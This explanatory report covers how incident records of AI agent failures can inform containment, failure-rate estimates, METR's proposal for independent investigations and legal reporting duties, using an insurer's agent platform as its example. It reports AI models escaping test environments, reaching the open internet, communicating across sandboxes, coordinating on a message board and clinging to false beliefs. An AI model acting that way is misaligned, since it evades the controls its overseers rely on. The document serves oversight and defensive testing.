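Detection that takes weeks or months can't stop a payment that leaves after 30 minutes. A faster approach is to block first and investigate afterwards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. But it might not have caught the false tip, because that model had permission to use the web and was filling in an ordinary form.

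### What incident records can support

An incident proves that a failure is possible, so one case is enough to disprove a claim that agents in separate sandboxes cannot communicate, or that agents will drop a false belief once a person corrects them. The AI Village team likewise calls its events existence proofs rather than controlled measurements.

Estimating how often a failure happens also requires the number of runs in which it could have happened. Companies rarely publish this number, and when they do, the estimate can depend heavily on which runs they count. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic's search found four models that had reached the open internet, or about one per 120 million transcripts. But most of those transcripts probably came from tasks that offered no such opportunity. An earlier review, described in Axios'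 *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), covered more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs. If all four cases had come from those runs, the rate would be about one in 35,000, more than 3,000 times as high.

Even an accurate rate may not apply to another platform. No model had solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks in OpenAI's tests, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to use the board when OpenAI let them work longer. The insurer's agents mostly have tasks they can finish, so they may be less inclined to look for a way round the rules. An illegible claim form might be an exception, and the insurer should include one in its fault-injection tests.

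Published incidents also give a distorted picture of how well containment works, because an operator that contains a fault has little reason to announce it. Suppose that 1,000 faults occur and operators contain 950 of them. If they publish half of the 50 that escape but only 1% of those they contain, the public record will show about 25 escapes and 10 contained faults. More than 70% of the published cases would be failures of containment, although only 5% of all the faults escaped. The catalogue of 63 budget overruns has the same weakness.

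The insurer can still use incidents as a source of tests. It could put an empty file called "approved claims" in the shared folder and see whether any agent treats it as proof of approval. It could also have a script pass messages between two agents through a shared service, let staff close that route, and then have the script try another. This would show whether staff look for the remaining routes or assume that the first repair was enough.

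### METR's proposal for investigating incidents

METR wants AI companies to log incidents of agent misbehaviour systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them closely. Investigators would first establish which models were involved, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed and whether the agents worked together or deceived anyone. They would then look for the root cause, including whether training had rewarded the behaviour, and assess whether the company's planned fixes would remove it.

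A full investigation would require much more access than METR received at OpenAI. Investigators would be able to run every model involved, interview staff, read complete transcripts and search the training data for similar behaviour. In some cases they might train a model without part of the data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, so investigators could first publish the basic facts from a narrower investigation.

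METR's proposal would make incident records much more informative about why models misbehave, but it would give a rate only if companies also logged how many runs they had and which faults they contained. METR had documented 44 incidents at the major developers before making the proposal, but a longer list alone would not provide that rate. For containment, the log should also record how long the stop took and how much unaffected work continued.

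An operator that rents its models, like the insurer, could carry out only part of such an investigation, because only the model provider can search the training data. The insurer can examine its own prompts, permissions and shared channels. If the document reader started making errors after a model update, the insurer might find out when they began but not what caused them.

### Who has to report an incident

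Companies that develop the most advanced models already have to report some incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour limit for large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). A first violation can cost up to $1 million.

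According to Fortune (2026), the EU AI Act similarly requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office within 15 days, and the most severe within two. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported the German wiki incident but would not say when, so outsiders could not tell whether the company had met the deadline. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of the US Congress had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them said the company had refused to answer.

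A short reporting deadline does not help with an incident that nobody has found. California's 15-day deadline, for example, starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that takes two months to notice one can still report it on time.

These duties do not cover every company that runs a platform of agents. The insurer builds no frontier models, so neither state law would require it to report the document reader's fault, and a wrong repair payment would be very unlikely to count as a critical safety incident anyway. The insurer also has no guarantee that its model provider will tell it about failures elsewhere. It could ask for a contract term that requires the provider to disclose incidents involving the models the insurer uses, in enough detail for the insurer to turn each one into a test.
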